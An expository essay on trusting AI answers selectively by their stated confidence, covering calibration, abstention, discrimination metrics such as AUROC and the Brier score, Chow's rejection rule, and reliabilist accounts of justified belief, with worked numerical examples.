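# Calibrated confidence and abstention as grounds for trusting AI answers selectively

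## What does it mean to trust an AI only when it is confident?

Selective trust in a language model means believing its answers only when it expresses confidence in them. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text of its own, including answers to factual questions. People usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, but selective trust depends on how often it is right when it expresses confidence.

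Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 60 right. It seems too unreliable to trust, because a reader who accepts every answer ends up with 40 false beliefs. Now suppose the model also marks 50 of its answers as certain, and 48 of those are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as certain | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Not marked | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |

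If a model marks 50 of its 100 answers as confident, and 48 of those are right, a reader who believes only the marked answers gains 48 true beliefs and 2 false ones. The marks help the reader decide which answers to believe, although the model's overall accuracy is unchanged. The proposal is to judge a source by how often it is right when it answers, or when it is confident, rather than by its overall accuracy. Whether beliefs formed this way are justified is a further question for epistemology. The reader withholds belief from the other 50 answers without thinking them false, since 12 of them are right and the reader cannot tell which.

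*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would score close to zero on a broad exam, but nobody would have reason to doubt its answer about gold. OpenAI's summary of the research, published under the same title, makes the general point that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer.

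The idea is much older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) described it as about sixty years old in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, where they applied it to programs that sort images into categories. They pair the program with a second function that decides, for each image, whether to release the answer or return "don't know". For example, they suggested that a self-driving system could hand control back to the human driver when it cannot cope. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) express the same hope for chatbots in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Users could rely on a chatbot's stated confidence if it indicated accuracy, but otherwise they may trust faulty answers or doubt good ones.

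### Measuring a confidence signal

Coverage is the share of questions a source answers, or answers above a chosen confidence threshold. In the table, it is 50% for a reader who accepts only marked answers. Reliability when answering is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 48 out of 50, or 96%. The remaining 4% is the error rate when answering, which Geifman and El-Yaniv call selective risk. The 12 right answers that the reader passes over are forgone correct answers, a loss that some authors call the utility tax. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage and increases the number of forgone correct answers, so a reliability figure means little without the corresponding coverage.

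The model could also attach a number to each answer, say 90% confidence to the marked ones and 40% to the others. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example that answers at 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. The model in the table is not quite calibrated. Its 90% answers are right 96% of the time, so it is underconfident by 6 points there, and its 40% answers are right 24% of the time, so it is overconfident by 16 points. Expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The two bands here hold equal numbers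 of answers, so the error is 11 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific numbers used. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,824 of them and 552 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,824 + 276) / 2,400 = 0.875.

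Confidence scores can have good discrimination without good calibration, and vice versa. Relabeling every "90%" as "60%" and every "40%" as "10%" raises the expected calibration error from 11 points to 25 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AUROC depends only on the ranking. Conversely, a model that gave 60% confidence to every one of its 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv accordingly require only that confidence rank the answers coherently, and they find the threshold by testing. Discrimination is enough to sort the answers, but calibration also lets a reader take "90%" at face value without running a test first.

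### The signals a user sees and the signals a developer can compute

A model can signal its confidence to a user with a number ("I'm 70% sure"), a hedge ("probably Lisbon") or a refusal. Numbers and hedges are both forms of verbalized confidence, meaning confidence that a model states in its output. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim. A strengthener, such as "I am sure that", does the opposite and makes an error more serious. A refusal is a cruder signal. If a model declines some questions and answers others without comment, the user has to treat the answer itself as the sign of confidence.

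Expressions of confidence have no fixed meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) draws on linguistics to show why. People hedge for reasons other than doubt. For example, telling a colleague that she might have misunderstood a paragraph can be simple politeness. A model that learns from human text may reproduce the hedging without the doubt, or fail to hedge when doubt is warranted. Numbers can mislead too, because people use round ones loosely and take "52%" to imply a precision that a model's figure may not have. Readers also can't tell from a figure alone whether a developer computed it by a separate method and had the model put it into words, or the model generated it as it generates any other text.

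Internal confidence is computed from a model's workings or from its repeated answers, rather than from its statements about itself. One source is the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a method in which the model produces an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true. The confidence score is the probability it assigns to "true" as against "false". Developers can also train a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to predict whether an answer is correct.

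Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly doesn't require access to its internals. If it is asked the same question ten times and the answers scatter, it has no stable answer. Because one answer can be worded in many ways, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group because each implies the other. The method then measures the spread over groups, which is lowest when all ten answers fall into one group and highest when each forms its own. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name one variant of a protein on one run and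 a different variant on the next. Someone with only a chat window could try a rough version of this check by hand.

### Abstention, policy refusal and requests for clarification

A model may decline to answer for several reasons, only one of which bears on what it knows. The literature uses "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts any refusal to answer as abstention and sorts the grounds into three: the question itself (ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's knowledge), the model's low confidence, and human values. Selective trust needs a narrower definition, in which abstention means declining to answer because the source does not know or is unsure, as in "I don't know when she was born." Policy refusal means declining because the content is disallowed, as in "I can't give out a private person's phone number." *Cannot or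 Should Not?* (2024) makes this distinction in its title. Its "cannot" category includes questions about events after the model's training text was collected and questions to which nobody has the answer.

A refusal's wording often hides whether the model lacks the answer or is declining on policy grounds. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that share a topic and a template, such as asking for help finding someone's phone number. In one version the person is fictional or otherwise unsupported, so there is nothing to find, while in the other the target is real and sensitive, so the model should not help. The replies can look much alike. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, separates evidence-based and safety-based refusals from generic ones, which give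 no clear reason, such as "I can't help with that." A tester who counts policy refusals as admissions of ignorance will overrate a model's grasp of its own limits. A user who makes the same mistake may conclude that the model lacks information it would have given correctly.

A model may also ask for clarification. When it asks "Which Springfield do you mean?", the user's question is missing a detail, and the model may be able to answer correctly for every Springfield. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), reviewing earlier classifications, separates unsafe requests from incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate ones. Of these, the incomplete requests are the ones a follow-up question can resolve. Until the user replies, a clarifying question counts as neither an answer nor an abstention.

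Replies that mix abstention with an answer are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues class "I can't answer the question, but I suppose it might be 1912" as partial abstention, whereas *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* would count it as an attempted answer because it commits to a date. The second practice seems better for selective trust. The reader may well use the date, so it should count towards coverage, with the hedge as its confidence signal.

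### How a fluent answer can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. It learns grammar and spelling well because their patterns recur everywhere. A little-known person's birthday may appear once or not at all, and it can't be worked out from other facts. Yet a sentence that begins "She was born on" calls for a date, and any date would be grammatical. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that, under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false answers about such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

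Later stages of training are supposed to remove these errors. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that this training falls short partly because most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who chases test scores ends up with a model that guesses. Its guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", because the vaguer answer cannot earn the mark.

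Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. Nothing in the wording of any one reply would have warned a reader. Fluency shows that a model has learned the language, and it writes about equally fluently whether or not it knows the fact.

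Here the disagreement among the three dates would have shown that the model was guessing. Other errors are more consistent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, since models can reproduce common human misconceptions. If a myth appears on thousands of web pages, a model could repeat it on every run with high token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and state that their method does not help with them.

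### What the proposal needs in order to work

Selective trust requires the AI's confidence signal to track correctness, even when the questions change, and the user to read that signal correctly and act on it.

The model in the table meets the first requirement by construction. If the 50 marks had been placed at random, about 30 of the marked answers would have been right, and a reader who believed only those answers would have been right no more often per answer than one who believed everything.

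A confidence signal that works on the questions used to test it may not work on new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv can guarantee a chosen error rate with high probability, but only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to set the threshold. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same concern about detectors trained on examples of past errors, which work only if those patterns hold in future questions. A model that was right 48 of the 50 times it said "certain" about geography may say it just as often about drug interactions, where nobody has checked its accuracy.

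The last requirement is that the user understand the confidence signal and act on it. Ulmer and colleagues report that words such as "possible" lack a consistent interpretation across speakers and situations, and that listeners who are weak with numbers may misread percentages, so users can misunderstand even a sound signal. The user must also avoid relying on unmarked answers, including those that sound right. Suppose she accepts half of the unmarked answers, and they are right at the same rate as the other unmarked ones. She then accepts 75 answers in total, of which 54, or 72%, are correct, compared with 96% of the marked answers alone.

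## How well must confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

A confidence signal can be worth following even if some of the answers it marks as reliable are wrong. How many errors a reader can tolerate depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, developed the basic rule for this tradeoff in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

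### The threshold for accepting an answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the reader, a wrong one costs her c points, and going without an answer is worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p × (1 + c) is greater than c, so she should accept the answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold is 50%. If it does 3 times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and at 9 times as much it is 90%.

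Chow's model counts losses instead of gains. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a program that incurs one loss for a wrong label and a fixed loss for declining to give one. The program should decline whenever its expected loss from answering is larger than the fixed loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and ε for declining, the program answers when 1 − p is below ε. Setting ε to 1 / (1 + c) gives the threshold above.

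Some readers also lose something by going without an answer. If that loss is s points, the same comparison lowers the threshold to (c − s) / (1 + c). A traveller with one minute to choose between two trains has little use for "I don't know", and might sensibly act on an answer that would be too uncertain for a historian checking a date.

The size of c also determines whether a system with 90% accuracy that cannot tell its right answers from its errors is more useful than one that answers 60% of questions with near-certainty and abstains on the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) calls the first system far less useful. Over 100 questions, the first earns 90 − 10c points and the second earns 60 if it makes no mistakes, so the second is ahead only when c is above 3. A penalty that high is plausible for drug doses, but for help with a pub quiz, the first system is better.

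### Coverage, error rate and the curve that relates them

Chow's rule requires the true probability that each answer is right and a measure of how bad an error is relative to abstaining, and often neither is available. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow's solutions cover the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate the difficulty of weighing errors by asking readers to imagine deciding how bad a driving error is relative to disengaging an autopilot. The alternative is to describe a source by how often it answers (its coverage) and how often those answers are wrong.

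El-Yaniv and Wiener give a formula for each. Let g(x) be 1 if the source answers question x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E standing for the average over all the questions the source may face,

coverage = E[g(x)]

error rate when answering = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered questions against coverage at each confidence threshold. At full coverage, the curve shows the source's overall error rate. If the confidence signal is useful, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks, whereas a flat curve means the reader gains nothing by accepting only the more confident answers.

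Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for programs that name the contents of photographs, and compared two confidence signals on the same program. The first was the highest probability the program assigned to any category. For the second, they ran the program several times with parts randomly switched off and measured how much its output varied. At 60% coverage, 10% of the accepted answers were wrong with the first signal and more than 20% with the second. On an easier set of small images in ten categories, the program was about 94% accurate before any answers were rejected, and accepting only 79% of its answers reduced the error rate among them to below 1%.

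Sedoc and colleagues report comparable figures for language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One model defends an answer while a second questions it, and the system reports the answer only if the second model accepts it and the first has not changed its answer. With GPT-5.4 defending and a smaller version of it questioning, the system reported 43% of its answers, and 97.6% of those were right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioning, it reported 77%, and 84.2% of those were right. Per 100 questions, the first pair gives about 42 right answers and 1 wrong one, and the second gives about 65 right and 12 wrong. The first pair is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

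El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much a source can answer if it must never be wrong. They studied an idealised setting without noise, in which one rule from a known set of candidates labels every case correctly. The source can safely answer wherever all the candidates that fit the training examples agree, because one of them is the true rule, and it must decline the other cases. With a finite set of candidates, the share of cases it must decline shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, even simple linear ones, in some situations it must decline every case. They conclude that aiming for a very small error rate may in general mean declining a very large share of cases.

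### Three sources with the same accuracy

Three imaginary sources show how far calibration and usefulness can come apart. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Source | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30 | 27 |
| A | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| A | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| B | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| C | 99% | 50 | 48 |
| C | 95% | 50 | 12 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated. C has the same counts as the model that marked half its answers as certain, but it assigns 99% confidence to the marked answers and 95% to the rest.

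Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 times what a right one gains, so the threshold is 75%.

| Source | Coverage | Reliability when answering | Forgone correct answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 33 | 27 − 9 = 18 |
| B | 0% | undefined | 60 | 0 |
| C, at face value | 100% | 60% | 0 | 60 − 120 = −60 |
| C, once the reader knows its code | 50% | 96% | 12 | 48 − 6 = 42 |

A's reader gives up 33 right answers to avoid 37 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at this value of c. B's reader has no basis for accepting one answer over another, so she rejects them all here and would accept them all if c were below 1.5.

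C does the most harm to a reader who takes its numbers at face value, because both of them clear the threshold. A reader who has checked a batch of its earlier answers knows to accept those marked 99% and reject those marked 95%, and does better with C than anyone can with A. This holds for any c between about 0.3 and 24, not just 3, and outside that range the informed reader of C and A's reader do equally well. The risk-coverage curves show the same advantage. A's error rate is 10% at 30% coverage and 27% at 70% coverage, while C's is 4% up to 50% coverage and about 25% at 70%. B's is 40% at every level of coverage.

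A reader who cannot say how bad an error is compared with an abstention might instead cap the error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as the cap allows, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The reader accepts every answer below some level of risk, rejects every answer above it, and if necessary accepts a random share of those exactly at that level. To apply the rule, she needs only a signal that ranks the answers correctly by risk, as C's does.

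The cut can still fall in different places. A reader of source A who caps her error rate at 25% can accept all 30 of the 90% answers, with 3 errors, and a random 30 of the 60% answers, with 12 errors on average. That makes 15 errors in 60, which meets her cap. But each answer in the second group has a 40% chance of being wrong, and at a penalty of 3 the whole set scores 45 − 45 = 0 points, compared with 18 for the first group alone. A source that is right 75% of the time when it answers may therefore be giving many answers whose chance of being right is well below 75%.

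### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. A scores 0.186, B scores 0.240 and C scores 0.363. C would have scored 0.250 if it had given every answer 50% confidence.

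Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) explains how the most useful source can score worst. It splits the score into three terms, which for answers that are simply right or wrong give

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the source is right overall, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three. The calibration term works like expected calibration error, except that it squares each band's gap before averaging. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is a different thing from reliability when answering.) Resolution is the same kind of average, but of the gap between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is large when the bands differ a lot in how often they are right. For C, the calculation is

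calibration term = 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.96)² + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.24)² = 0.253

resolution = 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.60)² + 0.5 × (0.24 − 0.60)² = 0.130

| Source | Uncertainty | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.186 | 0.763 |
| B | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.240 | 0.253 | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.875 |

Nearly all of C's penalty comes from the 95% label. Changing its 99% label to 96% and its 95% label to 24% removes the calibration term and leaves a Brier score of 0.110, the best of the three. Relabelling can't fix B, because it gives every answer the same label.

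C also carries more information than A, in the sense that someone who had only C's labels could make a source as good as A. She would take the answers C labels "99%" and, at random, relabel 55% of them as "90%", 40% as "60%" and 5% as "30%". Then she would do the same with the answers C labels "95%", with the shares reversed. On average, the new bands would have the same sizes and accuracies as A's. Nobody could build C from A, because A has no group of answers that is 96% right. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), which builds on work by DeGroot and Fienberg, calls this relation sufficiency. It shows that a source with more information in this sense has a better resolution term, both in the Brier score and in the wider family of scores that reward honest probabilities.

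Recalibrating a real model has much the same effect as relabelling C. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, trivia questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its own answer being true. They rescaled these probabilities using 500 other questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. The rescaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so the whole improvement was in calibration.

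Rescaling the probabilities made a large difference to which answers the system released. The experiment used confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, and scored right and wrong answers in proportions that matched each threshold. Averaged over the two thresholds, the system with raw probabilities answered 71% of the questions, got 36% of those wrong, and scored below zero, which is worse than answering none. With rescaled probabilities, it answered 20%, got 23% of those wrong, and scored slightly above zero. A separately trained checker, unlike rescaling, changed the order in which answers were ranked by confidence, and raised the AUROC to 0.852. With the checker, the system answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, so it answered more questions than with rescaled probabilities and had a lower error rate.

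A single correction may not be enough if a model's confidence is off by different amounts on different kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, a chatbot user who knew that a model overstated its confidence more in medicine than in geography could require a higher stated confidence on medical questions.

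### What an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.85 costs the reader

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews studies of factual question answering and reports AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best score on medical questions was 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Newer models have since replaced these, but Qwen3-14B's score of 0.779 is in the same range.

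To see what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a random confidence score. They drew the scores for right answers from a distribution that leans towards high values, and those for wrong answers from one that leans towards low values. The two distributions overlap widely, to imitate confidence profiles that an earlier study had measured in real models. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining loss would come from the overlap, and raised the threshold step by step.

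The simulated confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its wrong answers from 25% of questions to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28% of them, and this share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines, and so it understates how often an accepted answer is wrong. Converted to 100 questions, of which the model could get 75 right, the results look like this:

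| AUROC | Right answers kept | Wrong answers left | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 54 | 5 | about 8% |
| 0.95 | more than 71 | 5 | less than 7% |

A reader who wanted 95% of the accepted answers to be right would have to discard far more of the right answers. With the distributions that Yona and colleagues used for the 0.71 case, she would lose about 97% of them and keep roughly 2 of the 75.

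That result depends heavily on the shape of the distributions, however. Suppose another model gets 75 of 100 questions right, marks 32 of its right answers as certain, and never marks a wrong one. Its AUROC is also 0.71, because a marked right answer outranks every wrong one and an unmarked right answer ties with them, which counts as half: (32 + 43/2) / 75 = 0.713. But a reader who trusts only the marked answers keeps 32 right ones and accepts no wrong ones. In the simulation, a few wrong answers get scores close to the maximum, so even a very strict threshold lets some of them through. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while selective trust at high reliability uses only the top of it. Yona and colleagues themselves advise researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve, because a model with a respectable AUROC can still lose too many right answers at the error rate a user wants.

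The loss also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. With the same two distributions, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions would lose about 20% of its right answers in reducing its error rate to 5%, and one that is wrong on half of them would lose about 70%. A developer can therefore reduce this loss by teaching the model more facts, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions so far has come from teaching models more facts.

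The simulation also assumes that the model either answers outright or withholds its answer. Yona and colleagues would rather the model hedge doubtful answers, so that readers still get the correct ones.

### Could models separate right from wrong much better?

The simulation shows what follows if AUROC values stay at their current levels. Yona and colleagues also conjecture that models may be unable to do much better, because they lack the information needed to tell all their errors from their knowledge. The simulation doesn't support this conjecture, since the researchers chose the amount of overlap themselves.

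Part of their case rests on proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, and that a calibrated model must produce some false statements about facts it cannot infer from others. These results rule out a perfect model, but an imperfect one could still have an AUROC of 0.97 on the questions people ask it.

Classifiers that detect signs of truth in a model's activations generalise poorly to new kinds of question. Models also give some wrong answers with high internal confidence, which no threshold on that confidence will remove. Researchers have also trained models to confess misbehaviour. The training worked for intentional violations but did not carry over to factual errors, and Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. They add that longer reasoning often makes models hallucinate more and abstain less, and they interpret current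 models' scores on a test of obscure facts as evidence of the same trade-off.

One would expect all of this if models lacked the information, but also if they encoded what is true and researchers needed better probes to extract it. Yona and colleagues discuss the second possibility and object that it requires a single internal marker of truth that holds across the whole range of rare facts, which they doubt exists. Their objection seems too strong, because selective trust could work with a signal that picked out a large group of answers that were nearly always right, even if it couldn't sort the rest.

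The trained checker for Qwen3-14B gives some support to the rival view. It was a copy of the same model with a small amount of extra training, and it was given only the question and the proposed answer. It still ranked the trivia answers better, so the original AUROC reflected how the researchers had measured the model's confidence rather than the limit of what the model could provide. On a second set of questions, not used in its training, the AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.787. Both gains are substantial, but they leave the checker at about the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report, and well below the 0.95 at which the loss in their simulation becomes negligible. They knew of no method that came close to 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge.

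## Can a belief be justified if its source is unreliable overall but reliable when confident?

A reader who believes only the answers a model marks as certain can be right 96% of the time, even though the model is right only 60% of the time overall. This accuracy alone does not make the beliefs justified, since lucky guesses can also be true. Philosophers who tie justification to reliability come closest to supporting selective trust, but they have to decide whether the 96% or the 60% matters.

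### Two descriptions of the reader's process

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that perception, memory and good reasoning normally produce justified beliefs because they generally lead to truth, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified ones because they often lead to error. On his theory, known as process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can still be false. The believer also doesn't need to know that the process is reliable.

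The theory allows a faculty to be reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. In one of Goldman's examples, a man's belief that he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away, because eyesight is more reliable at close range. His eyesight might be poor on average across all distances, and he could still trust what he sees at 30 yards. A model's confidence might matter in the same way as distance.

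Whether the belief counts as reliably formed depends on how one describes the reader's process. Believing whatever the model says is right 60% of the time, while believing it only when it is confident is right 96% of the time. Goldman recognised that a process can be described more or less broadly, and that the description partly determines how reliable it is. A description that fits only one occasion makes the process either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem. A defender of selective trust therefore needs a reason to prefer the narrower description other than its higher accuracy.

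Goldman defines a process as a function that turns inputs into beliefs. He counts only what happens inside the believer, because justification depends on how well she handles the information that reaches her. The AI model's accuracy is therefore outside her process, and its confidence becomes part of that process only if it affects what she believes.

### Two users who accept the same answer

Mara and Theo both ask the model when the Suez Canal opened. It answers "1869" and marks the answer as certain, and both believe it. Mara would not have believed it without the mark. Theo ignores the marks and believes every answer.

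Mara and Theo read the same screen and formed the same belief, but by different processes. Mara believes the model only when it is confident, a process that is right 96% of the time. Theo's process is right 60% of the time because he believes the model whether or not it is confident, and he is still using that process when the model happens to be confident.

Pettigrew (2018) points out in *What is justified credence?* that two people can have the same attitude and the same evidence while only one of them is justified, because they base the attitude on different parts of that evidence. He adapts Juan Comesaña's solution to the generality problem, which describes a process by the attitude it produces and the ground on which the person bases it. Following William Alston, he defines the ground to include only the features of the input that the person takes into account. Mara's ground is that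 the model gave this answer and marked it as certain, while Theo's is only that the model gave it.

Asking whether someone would have believed an answer without the mark is a good way to tell what her belief is based on, but it can mislead. Suppose the mark convinced Mara of a date, but a friend would have told her the date if the mark had been missing. Her belief is based on the mark, even though she would have believed the date without it.

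Theo's belief is just as likely to be true as Mara's, since the answer they both received was marked, and a bystander who knew about the marks should give both beliefs the same odds. But philosophers distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding the belief because of them. Goldman calls these ex ante and ex post justification, and others call them propositional and doxastic justification. Theo has the same good grounds as Mara but doesn't base his belief on them.

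How reliable a process must be is a separate matter. Goldman leaves the threshold vague, as he thinks the ordinary notion of justification is. Pettigrew, following Kenny Easwaran, gives a formula. If a true belief is worth R and a false one costs W, believing is better than suspending judgement when the probability of truth is above

W / (R + W)

This has the same form as Chow's rule for accepting answers, except that R and W measure only the value of truth and the badness of error, not practical gains and losses. Easwaran assumes that W is larger than R. Otherwise, believing both a claim and its denial would be at least as good as suspending judgement on both. If W is three times R, the threshold is 75%, and only Mara's belief passes. If W is only 1.2 times R, the threshold falls to about 55% and Theo's passes too, so whether the two users differ depends on how seriously one takes error.

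### Track records and reasons for doubt

Goldman suggests a restriction that could mean Mara's belief is not justified. If the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserts would be a perfectly reliable process, but Goldman does not think the resulting beliefs would be justified. He therefore proposes that a process must be able to take inputs with any content, which excludes one that works only on beliefs of the form "the Pope asserts p". A rule that works only on beliefs of the form "the model is certain that p" looks very similar, so the restriction may exclude it too.

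One way to meet the restriction is to describe Mara as trusting any source that sounds confident. The reliability of that process depends on all the sources she meets, including boastful ones, so it may be low. She would do better to reason from experience. If she has seen that the model's marked answers are usually right, she can infer that this one probably is too, and she can use a track record this way on any subject. Goldman similarly allows that in an imaginary world where wishful thinking comes true, people who had learned this from experience and inferred their beliefs from it would be justified. On his theory, then, a user who has checked the marks has a much stronger justification for believing the marked answers than one who responds to the marks by habit.

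A reliable process is also not enough if the believer ignores reasons to doubt it. Goldman imagines a man whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. The memories are genuine, but the man has good reason to trust his parents and still believes the memories. Goldman judges those beliefs unjustified. He adds the condition that the believer must not have had another reliable process available, such as recalling and weighing what he had been told, that would have led him to give up the belief.

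Suppose a user has read in a trustworthy report that a model's "certain" label is unreliable for questions about drug interactions. Under this condition, she is not justified in accepting such an answer when it is labeled "certain", even if the report is mistaken and the label is reliable. But the condition doesn't require her to check every answer. Goldman says a belief can be justified even where gathering more evidence would have changed it.

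### Justified degrees of belief

A reader who accepts a model's 70% confidence in an answer will believe that answer only partially. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists cannot assess it by counting true beliefs.

Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, proposes that a process is reliable to the extent that it is calibrated. He compares this standard with the Brier score by applying both to three ways of identifying birds. In his example, there is a blue jay 95% of the time when a tree has a blue patch, but a cardinal only 70% of the time when it has a red patch, because berries are also red. The calibration score is the calibration term of the Brier score, and lower is better for both scores.

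| What the observer does | Credence | Bird is there | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees blue, expects a blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Sees red, expects a cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sees blue, expects a blue jay | 0.60 | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.17 |

The Brier score ranks the observer of blue jays, who is needlessly timid, above the observer of cardinals, who has responded to the red patch as well as anyone could. Dunn finds this ranking absurd as a measure of justification. Calibration is a better measure, and by it a credence of 0.7, or a report of one, can be as reliable as a near-certainty.

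Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, bases his account on evidence instead. In one of his examples, which could describe a chatbot, Jack knows that what he is saying is true in 60% of his assertions and false in the other 40%. A hearer who knows this habit, and nothing else about the subject, should have a credence of 0.6 in whatever Jack tells her, because the right credence depends on the hearer's grounds rather than the speaker's.

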